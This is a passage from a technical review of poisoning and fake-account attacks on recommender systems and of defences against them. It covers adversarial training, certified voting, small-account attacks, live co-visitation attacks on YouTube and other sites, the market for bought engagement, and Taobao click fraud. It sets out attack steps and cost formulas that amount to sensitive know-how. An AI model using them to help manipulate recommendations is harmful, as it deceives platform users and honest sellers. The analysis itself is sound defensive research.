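In another respect, the tests were harder than a platform's real task, because the detectors of Huang and colleagues and of Fang and colleagues used only ratings. A platform can also collect registration details, device information and timing data. Fifty accounts opened on one device in one afternoon would look suspicious whatever they rated. A platform that combines this evidence with ratings may therefore catch a larger share of fake users than these detectors did.

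### Why false alarms matter so much

Suppose a site has one million genuine users and 1,000 fake ones, and its detector catches 70% of the fake users but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones.

| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake users | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| Genuine users | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 990,000 |

If the site removes everyone the detector flags, it loses 10,000 genuine users to get rid of 700 fake ones. Only 6.5% of the flagged accounts are fake. Catching every fake user would raise that share only to 9%, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 41%.

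The detector used against Huang and colleagues' attack had a much higher false alarm rate than this example assumes. At an attack size of 5% on MovieLens 100K, it flagged about 36 fake users and about 122 genuine ones. At that rate, a site with a million genuine users would flag about 129,000 of them.

Some of the apparent success of detection may come from removing genuine users. Huang and colleagues note that, in small attacks, their detector removed many genuine users who had rated the target item, which lowered the item's hit ratio.

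Instead of deleting flagged accounts, a site can ask their owners for more proof of identity or give their ratings less weight during training. Reducing the weights can still make recommendations less accurate if the detector is often wrong. On Gowalla with no attack, GraphRfi lowered recall@20 from 11.35% to 10.43% with matrix factorisation, although it raised recall slightly with LightGCN.

### Training the recommender to withstand changes

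*Adversarial training* does not try to identify the fake users. Poisoning works by shifting the vectors that the recommender learns, so this defence trains the recommender to keep ranking items correctly even when its vectors shift. The training loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal L(\theta+\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\arg\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal L(\theta+\Delta)$$

where $\theta$ contains the user and item vectors, $\Delta$ is the most harmful shift of size $\epsilon$ or less, and $\lambda$ sets how much that worst case counts. In practice, training repeats these steps:

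1. Take a user, an item they chose and an item they did not, and compute a loss that is small when the chosen item scores higher.
2. Find the direction in which moving the vectors would raise the loss fastest, and move them a distance $\epsilon$ that way.
3. Compute the loss again at the shifted position.
4. Return to the original vectors and adjust them to reduce both losses.

Suppose Ana's vector is (2.0, 0.5) and the vector of a film she likes differs from T's by (0.3, −0.8). The film leads T by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. Moving Ana's vector by 0.5 in the worst direction reduces that lead by 0.43 points, which puts T ahead by 0.23. Ordinary training makes only a modest correction because the order is already right. Adversarial training also uses the shifted vector, which gives the wrong order, so it pushes the film further ahead.

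The standard version of adversarial training uses the same $\epsilon$ for everyone, but Zhang and colleagues argue that each user has a different limit. They analyse a simplified recommender with one item and ratings of +1 or −1, and prove that, under certain conditions, one round of adversarial training lowers the error more than one round of ordinary training. In this model, larger shifts improve the bounds on how much the error falls, up to a limit that rises with the length of the user's vector. The proof assumes that users' vectors follow a normal distribution, so the result may not hold for real data.

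Their method, PamaCF, sets the size of the shift for each user:

$$\epsilon_u=\rho\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|p_u\|-\overline{\|p\|}}{\overline{\|p\|}}\right)$$

where $\overline{\|p\|}$ is the average length of the users' vectors, $\rho$ is the maximum shift and $\sigma$ is again the smooth step function, which rises from 0 to 1. A user whose vector has average length gets half of $\rho$. One with a vector twice as long gets 73% of it, and one with a vector close to zero gets 27%.

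The table shows how PamaCF changed the results of the attack comparison described earlier. Each cell gives HR@50 in per cent, first without the defence and then with it.

| Model and data | Random | Bandwagon | Huang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, Gowalla | 0.148 → 0.070 | 0.120 → 0.064 | 0.201 → 0.021 | 0.246 → 0.079 |
| Matrix factorisation, Yelp | 0.035 → 0.010 | 0.073 → 0.028 | 0.223 → 0.135 | 0.153 → 0.045 |
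| Matrix factorisation, MIND | 0.032 → 0.012 | 0.169 → 0.016 | 0.023 → 0.000 | Out of memory |
| LightGCN, Gowalla | 0.234 → 0.053 | 0.639 → 0.194 | 0.231 → 0.116 | 0.718 → 0.336 |
| Neural matrix factorisation, Gowalla | 0.404 → 0.074 | 0.887 → 0.168 | 0.047 → 0.032 | 0.210 → 0.186 |

PamaCF lowered the average hit ratio in all 19 cases, by about 70% on average for the simple attacks and 57% for the optimised ones. The weakest result, against Tang and colleagues' attack on neural matrix factorisation, is small enough to be due to chance.

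The defence sometimes increased the optimised attacks' relative advantage. On Yelp, Huang and colleagues' attack reached three times as many people as the bandwagon attack when there was no defence, and nearly five times as many when there was. On LightGCN, the lead of Tang and colleagues' attack over the bandwagon attack grew from an eighth to almost three quarters. On Gowalla with matrix factorisation, however, the defence removed most of the optimised attacks' lead.

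Standard adversarial training was less reliable. It cut the hit ratio of Huang and colleagues' attack from 0.201% to 0.034% on Gowalla with matrix factorisation, but the hit ratio of the random attack rose from 0.148% to 0.201%. On neural matrix factorisation, Tang and colleagues' attack reached twice as many people with adversarial training as with no defence. Results varied widely between runs, so some of these increases may be due to chance.

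Removing clicks that fit the learned vectors poorly was an even worse defence. On Yelp, it roughly tripled the random attack's hit ratio, perhaps because it discarded unusual genuine clicks and kept the fake ones.

Zhang and colleagues also compare PamaCF with the best other defence for each attack, counting the undefended model as one option. They report an average reduction in the targets' hit ratio of 45% in their introduction and 50% in their results section. The individual reductions in their main table average about 49%.

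Without an attack, PamaCF improved recall on all the datasets and models tested. With matrix factorisation on Gowalla, it raised recall@20 from 11.35% to 13.48%. Most of that gain comes from adversarial training in general, since the standard version reached 13.06%. In image recognition, by contrast, adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

The attackers in these tests did not take the defence into account, so the results don't show how well PamaCF would work against attackers who did.

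### A guarantee for any fake data

Attackers can design new attacks to exploit a defence's weaknesses, which may then lead to a new defence. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, try to end this cycle with a recommender whose resistance does not depend on what ratings the fake users give. If an attacker adds at most $e$ fake users, at least $r$ of the N items the system would have recommended to a person without the attack stay on their list. This holds whether the fake ratings are random, average or the best any optimisation could find.

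The method works by voting:

1. Draw a random sample of $s$ users from the data and train a separate recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Let this recommender suggest one item to each user in its sample.
3. Repeat many times.
4. Recommend to each person the N items with the most votes.

Fake users can affect only the recommenders whose samples include them. The chance that a sample contains no fake user is

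$$q=\binom{n}{s}\Big/\binom{n+e}{s}$$

where $n$ is the number of genuine users. With the 943 users of MovieLens 100K and samples of 200, a single fake user appears in 21% of the samples. With five fake users, 70% of the samples contain at least one, and with ten, 91% do.

The proof assumes the worst about every sample that contains a fake user, namely that the attacker decides how its recommender votes. It then asks whether those votes could be enough to change the list. To leave fewer than $r$ protected items on Ana's list, an attacker has to lift $N-r+1$ other items above the protected item with the $r$-th most votes. He cannot do this if

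$$\underline p_r>\min_{1\le c\le N-r+1}\frac{\overline p_c+a}{c},\qquad a=\frac{s}{(n+e)\,q}-\frac{s}{n}$$

Here $\underline p_r$ is a lower bound on that protected item's share of the votes, and $\overline p_c$ is an upper bound on the combined share of $c$ rivals. The term $a$ represents the votes the attacker can add and grows quickly with $e$. The formula divides by $c$ because each recommender casts only one vote per person, so the added votes are divided among the rivals.

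The formula also limits how many fake users the guarantee can cover. An item's share cannot exceed $s/n$, because only samples that include Ana vote on her list. For MovieLens 100K with samples of 200 and ten-item lists, that maximum is 0.21. With 11 fake users, $a/10$ is 0.26, so the formula guarantees nothing on anyone's list. The guarantee covers at most ten fake users, or about 1% of the number of genuine ones, and most people's lists will lose it with fewer. For MovieLens 1M with samples of 500, the limit is 27 fake users, or 0.45%. Many tests of optimised attacks use attack sizes of 1% to 5%.

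Smaller samples extend the guarantee to more fake users. On MovieLens 100K, samples of 50 would raise the limit to about 46 fake users, but each recommender would then learn from only 50 people. Jia and colleagues found the same trade-off in their experiments, where larger samples gave stronger guarantees against very few fake users, but those guarantees weakened faster as the number of fake users rose.

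The same calculation can guarantee that some of the items a person likes stay on their list. If at least three of Ana's held-back test items must appear on her ten-item list whatever the attacker does, her *certified precision* is 0.3. Jia and colleagues compared PORE with an earlier voting method designed for classifiers, which analyses each item separately. On MovieLens 10M, the earlier method's certified precision fell to zero with a single fake user, while PORE's stayed above zero.

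Without an attack, the voting reduces accuracy only slightly. The table shows precision@10, the percentage of the ten recommended items that are among the person's held-back test items. The first method compares items, like the item-based neighbourhood method. The second, Bayesian personalised ranking, learns to score items the person chose above others.

| Method | MovieLens 100K, ordinary | MovieLens 100K, PORE | MovieLens 1M, ordinary | MovieLens 1M, PORE |
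|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-based | 33.1 | 33.3 | 27.0 | 26.3 |
| Bayesian personalised ranking | 35.0 | 35.2 | 32.4 | 36.3 |

These figures come from samples of 300 and 1,000 users, which are larger than the defaults of 200 and 500. On MovieLens 100K, samples of 300 lower the limit from ten fake users to six. But Jia and colleagues report that accuracy without an attack was similar across the sample sizes they tried.

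The method takes much more computing than training a single recommender. By default it trains 100,000 recommenders, so on MovieLens 100K it processes about 21,000 times as many user records as a single training run on the full data. The recommenders can train in parallel. Far fewer are enough for good recommendations, but the large number makes the estimates of the vote shares more precise, and the guarantee weakens when those estimates are uncertain. On MovieLens 10M, Jia and colleagues reduced the number to 1,000.

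The calculation also requires vote shares from data without fake users, which a live site cannot measure directly if it already has fake users.

The guarantee also does little to limit promotion. If nine of Ana's ten recommendations are certain to stay, an attacker can still put his target in the tenth place, and he could do the same on every other user's list. The target's hit ratio could then reach 100% even though each person kept 90% of their original recommendations. Preventing this would require an upper limit on how many people can see the target, which Jia and colleagues leave to future work.

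## How many fake accounts does an attack need?

Published attacks have used between one and several hundred fake accounts. The number needed probably depends more on how many genuine ratings the target item already has, and on whose recommendation lists the attacker wants it to appear in, than on how many users the service has. Attacks with ten or fewer accounts have worked in simulations, but the evidence for them is limited.

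### A share of users or a number of accounts?

According to *IndirectAD*, a common reason for doubting that poisoning is a practical danger is that earlier attacks needed fake accounts amounting to more than 1% of the user base. On a service with a million users, that would be more than 10,000 accounts. Many sites limit how many accounts one device or internet address can open, and running accounts takes money and labour. An attack that needed only 0.05% would require 500 accounts on the same service.

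The 1% figure overstates what earlier attacks needed. Fang and colleagues' attack had a large effect on Yelp data at 0.5%, and Lam and Riedl's 25 accounts were 0.3% of their users. Converting 1% to 10,000 accounts is also doubtful, because it assumes that an attack needing nine accounts on a site with 943 users would need about a thousand times as many on a site with a million.

The number of fake accounts an attack needs depends mainly on how many genuine users have rated the target item. Genuine users who have not rated it do not affect the result of Shams and Leith's formula. In the earlier example with two groups of users, if $k$ users in group A have rated the target, an attacker needs $4(1+k)$ accounts to close four fifths of the gap between that group's predicted rating and a 5, whatever the size of the service.

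| Genuine ratings from A users | Accounts needed | Share of 10,000 users | Share of 1 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.04% | 0.0004% |
| 20 | 84 | 0.84% | 0.0084% |
| 200 | 804 | 8.04% | 0.0804% |

The table holds everything else constant, but a larger service usually has a larger catalogue, so more items compete for each list and the target needs a higher score. Its items also collect more ratings. A direct test would add genuine users while keeping the fake accounts and the target's ratings fixed. None of the experiments described so far did that.

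The share of false data does matter for overall accuracy. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, study recommenders whose predictions are a weighted mix of what the genuine data imply and what the false data imply. As a person rates more products, it becomes clearer which of the two describes them better, and the false data lose weight. If a fraction $r$ of the data is false and the person has rated $n$ products, then

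$$\text{average distortion}\le\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

where distortion measures how far the false data shift the predicted probabilities. Suppose such a system predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time, and 10% of its ratings are false. It can still promise 75% to anyone who has rated at least 21 products. With 1% false ratings and ten rated products, the same inequalities limit the loss to about two percentage points.

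This bound applies to any false ratings, optimised or not, but only to the average over products. Yan and Van Roy state that it guarantees nothing about a single product, and a promotion attack needs to affect only one. The bound also does not hold for nearest-neighbour methods.

The number of accounts needed also depends on how active the targeted users are. *Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users* (2019) found that very active users resisted attacks better than slightly active ones on MovieLens, but that the reverse was true on Yelp, where the data are about 40 times sparser. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, adding accounts strengthened the attack on both MovieLens 1M and Gowalla, but adding clicks to each account helped only up to a point, so extra clicks can't fully make up for a shortage of accounts.

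### Promoting an easier item first

*IndirectAD* (November 2025, since revised) is designed to need fewer accounts. It promotes the target through a *trigger item* that the intended audience is more likely to accept. For example, the target might be a manual on bookbinding and the audience might be people who read crime novels. A few accounts might get a new crime novel onto these readers' recommendation lists. If the same accounts also click on the manual, training pulls the two books' vectors together, and the manual benefits from the novel's appeal. Unlike in AlignPoison, the readers don't have to choose the trigger first.

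The attack works as follows:

1. Train a surrogate matrix factorisation on part of the site's data.
2. For each candidate item, run one round of optimisation to promote it and record how far the attack loss falls. The item with the largest fall becomes the trigger.
3. Create fake users with random clicks, and add both the trigger and the target to every one.
4. Adjust the clicks by gradient steps, retraining the surrogate along the way, to minimise

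$$\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{target}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{trigger}}$$

5. After each step, put back the trigger or the target wherever the step has removed it.

The two losses measure how poorly each item ranks for the audience. $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the experiments, so both items count equally. The attacker computes the fake users from half the dataset, and the recommender then trains on all of it.

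### Ten accounts on Amazon Books

The main comparison is with Tang and colleagues' attack, which promotes the target directly. The table shows HR@20, in per cent, on the Amazon Books data for two types of audience, a cluster of similar users and a random third of all users.

| Attack size | Audience | Attack | Matrix factorisation | Item-based autoencoder | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
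| 0.1% | Similar users | Tang and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0.0952 |
| 0.1% | Similar users | *IndirectAD* | 1.1429 | 0.7619 | 0.7619 |
| 0.1% | Random users | Tang and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0.0156 |
| 0.1% | Random users | *IndirectAD* | 0.4019 | 0.2849 | 0.4956 |
| 0.05% | Similar users | Tang and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05% | Similar users | *IndirectAD* | 0.3810 | 0.0952 | 0.4762 |
| 0.05% | Random users | Tang and colleagues | 0 | 0.0039 | 0.0312 |
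| 0.05% | Random users | *IndirectAD* | 0.0117 | 0.0234 | 0.3278 |

The rise from 0 to 1.1429% took ten fake users. The paper reports only percentages, but every value for similar users is a whole multiple of 1/1,050, which suggests that 1.1429% means 12 hits. By the same reasoning, halving the attack left 4 hits on matrix factorisation, 1 on the item-based autoencoder and 5 on the variational autoencoder. Twelve hits against none is unlikely to be luck, though the single hit on the item-based autoencoder could easily be.

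The values for random users look like multiples of 1/25,625, so 0.4019% would be 103 hits. The attack therefore got many more hits in the random group, even though the hit ratio there was lower. Ten accounts seem to be 0.1% of only the half of the users that the attacker worked with, so the whole dataset would have about 20,000 users. A third of them is far fewer than 25,625 people, so the hits are probably summed over several target items, and each item reached fewer people than the total number of hits.

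The targets in the table were fairly popular items, between the 75th and 95th percentiles of popularity. For items below the 75th percentile, with random users and an attack size of 0.1%, the hit ratio ended between 0.07% and 0.15%. With an attack size of 0.05%, an item from the less popular half of the catalogue reached a hit ratio of 0.0039% on matrix factorisation, which the paper counts as a successful promotion, although it would be a single hit.

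On data from the game shop Steam, the attack raised the hit ratio from zero to between 0.8% and 0.9% at an attack size of 0.1%, and to between 0.1% and 0.8% at 0.05%. The evidence from MovieLens 1M is weaker. The clean score is measured without fake users, so it should not depend on the attack size. Yet the highest of the three models' clean scores is 6.41% in the results for 0.1% and 7.04% in those for 0.05%. That difference of 0.63 percentage points is as large as the attack's average gain over the clean scores at 0.1%.

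### Do the numbers support the claim?

Some of the Books results are inconsistent. With random users and matrix factorisation, the clean hit ratio is 0.0055% for lists of ten but zero for lists of 20. A longer list from the same model would include every hit from the shorter one, so the two figures must come from different runs.

The baseline's score also changes between tables. Tang and colleagues' attack has a hit ratio of zero at 0.1% fake accounts in the table above, but 0.3059% in a later table that *IndirectAD* describes with the same dataset and model. The later table doesn't give the targets' popularity. More popular targets could explain the gap, since the most popular 5% of books had a hit ratio of 0.67% on this model without any attack. If the targets were the same, *IndirectAD*'s lead for random users would shrink to about a third of the baseline's score (0.4019% against 0.3059%).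 Where the paper gives standard deviations, its lead at 0.05% fake accounts is smaller than one standard deviation.

To test how much computing the trigger adds, another comparison uses a simpler rule that picks an item ranked much higher for the intended audience than for everyone else. With this rule, the attack reached 0.5268% on matrix factorisation at 0.1%, against 1.1429% with the computed trigger. But neither 0.5268% nor any of the rule's other results is a multiple of 1/1,050, and they fit the random users' denominator much better. If the rule was tested on random users, it beat the computed trigger in four of six cases, and computing the trigger helped only on the variational autoencoder.

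These comparisons don't include a simple attack. The most useful control would be ten fake accounts that contain the trigger, the target and random fillers. A similar control produced most of the effect in the AlignPoison experiments, so pairing the trigger with the target might produce much of the effect here too. The zero scores for Tang and colleagues' attack show that direct promotion failed at this size, but not that the other clicks in the fake accounts need optimising.

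### Are ten accounts harder to find?

*IndirectAD* tested a detector called Catch the Black Sheep, which starts from a few suspicious actions and spreads suspicion through the network of users and items. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random fake user as more suspicious than a random genuine one; guessing gives 0.5. The highest AUC was 0.22, which the paper cites as evidence that its fake users are hard to detect.

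An AUC that far below 0.5 means the detector tended to rank genuine users as more suspicious than fake ones. A site that discovered this could reverse the ranking and get an AUC of at least 0.78. Even at 0.78, about 4,400 of 20,000 genuine users would on average look more suspicious than a given fake user, so the site would still struggle to find ten fake accounts this way.

The link between the two items may be easier to detect. If 100 of 20,000 users clicked on the trigger and 20 clicked on the target, we would expect 0.1 users to have clicked on both by chance. Ten fake accounts, each clicking on both, raise that number to at least ten. According to the revised paper, putting the same pair in every account can leave a detectable pattern, and the paper suggests that sites watch for sudden jumps in how often two items occur together. It also reports that part of the promotion effect remains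 when only some accounts contain both items.

The revision also limits its conclusions to public benchmark datasets. It does not claim that the attack would get past a commercial platform's fraud and bot detection.

### A single fake account

Huang and Li (2023), in *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems*, designed SUI-Attack, which uses only one fake account. The attacker knows all the ratings but not the recommender. A neural network learns the statistics of genuine users, such as how far their ratings deviate from item means. It then generates statistics for the fake user that should give the account a strong influence on the model, and selects up to 50 items to match those statistics. Most are items that people rated alongside the target, with some popular ones added as cover.

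The study is unusual in testing simple attacks with the same number of accounts. It covers three datasets and seven recommenders, with five random targets per dataset. The table gives HR@50 as a percentage, averaged over all 21 combinations of dataset and recommender.

| Attack | One account | Fifty accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.3 | 28.3 |
| Segmented | 4.4 | 24.7 |
| Bandwagon | 2.7 | 24.8 |
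| AUSH | 7.8 | 34.7 |
| SUI-Attack | 22.0 | 36.5 |

With one account, SUI-Attack beat all three simple attacks in every combination, and its average was 3.5 times that of the random attack. With fifty accounts, its average was only 1.3 times that of the random attack, and at least one simple attack beat it in 7 of the 21 combinations. Careful design seems to matter most when the attacker has few accounts, but the attack has to be designed for that situation. AUSH, which learns to imitate real profiles, did little better than the random attack with one account.

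The high percentages are hard to interpret because Huang and Li don't report hit ratios without an attack or how much results varied between runs. In one case, a single random account appears to put the target on 30% of people's lists. An average item in that catalogue of 8,491 items would appear on only 0.6% of lists, so the targets may have had high scores before the attack. The comparisons between attacks are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

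The datasets are also small, with 1,208 to 2,928 users. In the smallest dataset, the average item has just over three ratings, so a rating from one fake account increases the target's total by almost a third. An obscure product on a large site could have as few ratings, but the study did not test one. The study describes the attack as virtually undetectable because one account is hard to find among many, but its detection experiment used fifty fake accounts.

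### Sixty playlists in a large dataset

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) offers better evidence that a small group can affect a large system. The researchers studied a strategy in which fans promote a new song by adding it to their existing playlists. They used a public version of a recommender model that the music service Deezer has used for its customers. They trained it on Spotify's Million Playlist Dataset and did not alter either live service.

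Their main measure, *amplification*, is the share of test playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of training playlists that the fans changed. Amplification reached up to 25 when the fans changed 60 playlists. If the training data held about a million playlists, 60 would be 0.006% of them, and at an amplification of 25 the model would recommend the song for about 0.15% of test playlists.

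The fans used no optimisation and did not need to know the model's parameters. One of their rules puts the new song directly after the rarest song in each playlist. Nearly half the songs in the dataset occur only once, so a single placement can outweigh everything the model has learned about what follows such a song. Another rule concentrates the effort by putting the new song just before the songs most common in the group's playlists. Putting the new song at the same position in every playlist was largely ineffective, even with the same number of playlists.

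An outsider with new accounts would find this harder, because the fans added a single song to each of their real playlists, which already reflected people's tastes. The first rule also requires an estimate of how rare each song is across the whole service, for which Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tried public stream counts. But the fans chose where to add the song by counting how often other songs occur, without using a surrogate model.

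## What is known about attacks on live platforms?

Researchers have tested very few attacks on live platforms. The main exception is *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017), which reports an optimised attack that had some success on each of YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. Fraudsters routinely manipulate large platforms, but the documented cases involve simpler methods, such as buying likes or hiring people to click on products. None of the studies described here shows a fraudster using computed fake users.

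### "People who viewed this also viewed"

Lists with headings like this one often come from a *co-visitation recommender*, which counts how often visitors open two items in the same session. It calculates the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ as

$$s_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{f(w_i,w_j)}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of joint visits and $w_i$ is the total number of visits to item $i$. The page for item $i$ then lists the items most similar to it. According to the companies' own publications, which Yang and colleagues cite, YouTube used the product $w_iw_j$ for $f$ and Amazon used its square root.

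Dividing by popularity stops the best-known items from appearing on every list, but it also favours obscure ones. Ten joint visits count for more if an item has had 100 visits than if it has had 10,000. YouTube therefore left out videos with fewer than a minimum number of views, $\tau$.

The attacker chooses some *anchor items* and fakes joint visits to each anchor and the target until the target appears on the anchors' lists. Like filler items in the earlier attacks, the anchors determine which users see the target.

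To get onto the list of anchor $j$, the target $t$ has to overtake the item in last place, $k$. With YouTube's formula, the anchor's own visits cancel out, and $m_j$ false joint visits are enough if

$$\frac{w_{jt}+m_j}{w_t+m_j}>\frac{w_{jk}}{w_k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad w_t+m_j\ge\tau$$

Suppose item $k$ has 1,000 visits, 50 of them shared with the anchor, and the target has 200 visits, none of them shared. Eleven false joint visits would raise the target's shared fraction to 11/211, just above item $k$'s 5%. If the site excluded items with fewer than 500 visits, the attacker would need 300 false visits to bring the target up to that minimum.

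Both conditions are linear in $m_j$ once rearranged, so the attacker can work out the cost of each anchor in advance. He then chooses which anchors to use within a total budget of $M$ false visits:

$$\max_{a}\sum_j a_jp_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j a_jm_j\le M,\quad a_j\in\{0,1\}$$

Here $a_j$ is 1 if the attacker uses anchor $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_j$ is the share of all site visits that go to that anchor, estimated from past visits. Because each choice is yes or no, this is a knapsack problem, which is harder to solve exactly than the standard linear programme Yang and colleagues call it. If fractional choices are allowed, the problem becomes linear, and the attacker can solve it by taking the anchors with the highest $p_j/m_j$ until the budget runs out. This is much easier than attacking matrix factorisation, because the recommender has no parameters to train.

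The calculation leaves out the fact that each false visit made for one anchor also raises the target's total visits, which lowers its similarity to every other anchor. In the example, without a minimum number of views, ten anchors would need 21 joint visits each instead of 11. With twenty anchors, no number of joint visits would be enough if each visit to the target is shared with only one anchor. An attacker who watches the lists during the attack can partly correct for this.

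Yang and colleagues tested their attack, which computes which items to use as anchors, on an artificial site with 100,000 items. They compared it with two simpler attacks, one using the most popular items as anchors and the other using random items. Their attack gave the target more exposure than either, whether the attacker knew all the visit counts or could see only the recommendation lists. With 5,000 false visits, an attacker who saw only the lists got almost a third as much exposure as one who knew all the counts.

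### The tests on five sites

On each site, Yang and colleagues chose 40 random targets, 20 to promote and 20 to demote. They demoted a target by promoting the items ranked just below it. The researchers spent about a week estimating the data they could not see, then attacked for three weeks from one computer. They kept the attacks small and reported them to the companies.

| Site | Result of promotion | What limited the attack |
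|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Target on the lists of more than 200 videos on average | Anchors had only 500 to 10,000 views |
| eBay | A smaller share of anchors won than on YouTube | The site favoured visits by registered users |
| Amazon | Some success on slow-selling products | The view-based list disappeared when sales rose |
| Yelp | Target on the lists of more than 20 restaurants on average | Lists covered one city, and some entries never moved |
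| LinkedIn | Target on about 15 more lists on average | The test covered only about 1,200 people |

The YouTube result is the strongest. More than half of the chosen anchors showed the target, and for each target these anchors had over 600,000 views in total. That is an average of roughly 3,000 views per anchor, so most were fairly minor videos. The 600,000 counts views the anchors already had, not people who saw the target. Yang and colleagues did not measure how many visitors the recommendation lists sent to the targets.

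The researchers also tested personal recommendations on YouTube, using 25 of their own accounts as victims. The more false joint visits they made, the more of these accounts received the target in their top ten recommendations.

Knowing how popular the anchors were seems to have helped the attacks. YouTube displayed view counts, but the other four sites did not, so the researchers estimated popularity on those sites from information such as the number of reviews. In the simulation, showing view counts only in ranges of 2,000 reduced the attack's effect by about 40%.

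The live tests do not show how much the optimisation contributed, because Yang and colleagues tried the simple attacks only in the simulation. They also describe no comparison with items they did not attack. Recommendation lists change on their own, so some targets would probably have dropped off some lists over three weeks without a demotion attack. Chance is a much less likely explanation for a random video appearing on 200 new lists.

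The experiment is also nearly ten years old. By the time it was published, Google researchers had described a deep-learning recommender for YouTube, and Yang and colleagues said it was unclear whether their attack would work on it. None of the studies described here repeats the experiment on a current version of any of the five sites.

### The trade in fake engagement

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has tested social media platforms six times since 2019 by buying fake engagement and recording what happens to it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest round. Between September and November 2025, the centre used ten sellers to buy likes, comments, shares, views and followers for 126 posts on seven platforms. About 30,000 fake accounts delivered roughly 99,000 likes, comments, shares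 and views.

The report gives the cost as €252, but it gives the same total for a separate test with paid adverts, so the exact cost is unclear. Even at twice that sum, each like or comment would have cost about half a cent. A fake account cost 0.8 cents on Instagram, 1.3 cents on X, 8.6 cents on Facebook and 71.5 cents on VKontakte, a Russian social network.

The table shows how much the platforms removed, in per cent.

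| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96 | 70 |
| X | 82 | 43 |
| YouTube | 55 | 56 |
| Bluesky | 55 | 100 |
| Facebook | 39 | 79 |
| Instagram | 22 | 84 |
| TikTok | 4 | 68 or 83 |

The report gives two different figures for TikTok's remaining engagement. On average, the platforms removed 50% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. Delivery also slowed, with about 77% of the engagement the researchers ordered arriving within three days in 2025, compared with about 96% in 2024.

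Deleting a fake account does not necessarily remove its engagement. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts, but most of their engagement stayed online, and on Bluesky all of it did. If a recommender also keeps the clicks of deleted accounts in its training data, the attack can continue to work after the deletion. The experiment by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues did not measure recommendations, so it doesn't show whether this happens, or whether the bought engagement made the platforms show the posts to more people.

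User reports had little effect. Five days after the researchers reported a sample of the surviving accounts, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them. TikTok removed the fake activity on the posts the researchers sent it directly, but not on the others.

### What enforcement records reveal

The platforms' own enforcement reports are hard to compare. According to Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, TikTok publishes the most detail, including its action against covert influence campaigns. Meta reports how many fake accounts it removes from Facebook but gives no equivalent figure for Instagram. YouTube counts channels removed for spam, misleading content or scams, and Bluesky publishes annual totals. X's latest report covers 2024. Removal counts also don't show how many fake accounts a platform missed, or whether fake accounts changed anyone's recommendations.

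Payments are difficult to trace too. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit examined the ten cryptocurrency payments in the experiment and could follow only four of them to the seller. One seller's address, apparently controlled from Russia, had received about $265,000 in 681 payments since September 2023. Another seller's address had received about $124,000 in 1,307 payments. These figures are probably minimums, since a seller can use many addresses.

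The main legal concern in the report is that a cryptocurrency exchange serving the Russian seller might be breaching EU sanctions. That would depend on which company runs the seller's account and on the seller's nationality or residence, not on whether the seller had manipulated a recommender.

### Fake clicks on Taobao

Fraudsters on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site in China, target the recommender directly. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls the fraudsters' method the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack. Groups of people click on both a popular product and a low-quality one, so that the recommender treats the two as related and suggests the second to people interested in the first.

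The Taobao attack, the attack of Yang and colleagues, and *IndirectAD* all link the target to an item with wider appeal. Unlike the other two, the Taobao attack, as described, needs no calculation, because anyone can find a popular product and click on it.

In *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked at Alibaba, call this a common form of fraud on Taobao. They studied 3.1 million clicks by about 996,000 customers. Of these clicks, 0.62% (about 19,000) are labelled fraudulent and 3.53% legitimate. The other 96% are unlabelled, so the data cannot show how common the fraud is.

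The labels also mix real and staged attacks. Alibaba's experts identified some of the fraudulent clicks by hand. Others came from unusually dense groups of customers and products, where the researchers marked clicks as attacks even when the experts were not fully convinced. The rest came from buyers and sellers the researchers hired to carry out attacks under controlled conditions.

Yu and colleagues also describe review fraud in which groups of fake accounts give a product top ratings and rate ordinary products as filler to look genuine. They tested their detector on this kind of fraud by simulating it on records of ratings between Bitcoin traders. The simulation drew the filler ratings from a normal distribution, much as the simple attacks do, so the test is not evidence of how real review fraudsters choose their fillers.

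### Why are there no known cases of optimised fraud?

The only optimised attack on a live platform in these studies is the one Yang and colleagues ran themselves. *IndirectAD* mentions fake accounts on Facebook and Twitter as a real-world example of poisoning. Such accounts may well affect recommendations, but their existence doesn't show that anyone used optimisation to choose their clicks.

Simple fraud may be cheap enough that attackers have little reason to optimise. Optimisation mainly reduces the number of accounts needed, and at about a cent each, using 100 fewer saves a euro, but the attacker has to collect data and train a surrogate model. Adding more accounts also reduced the advantage of optimised attacks in many of the experiments on sparse data. Attackers can also buy real exposure. In the 2025 experiment, adverts run from bought accounts got 206,234 views for €130.

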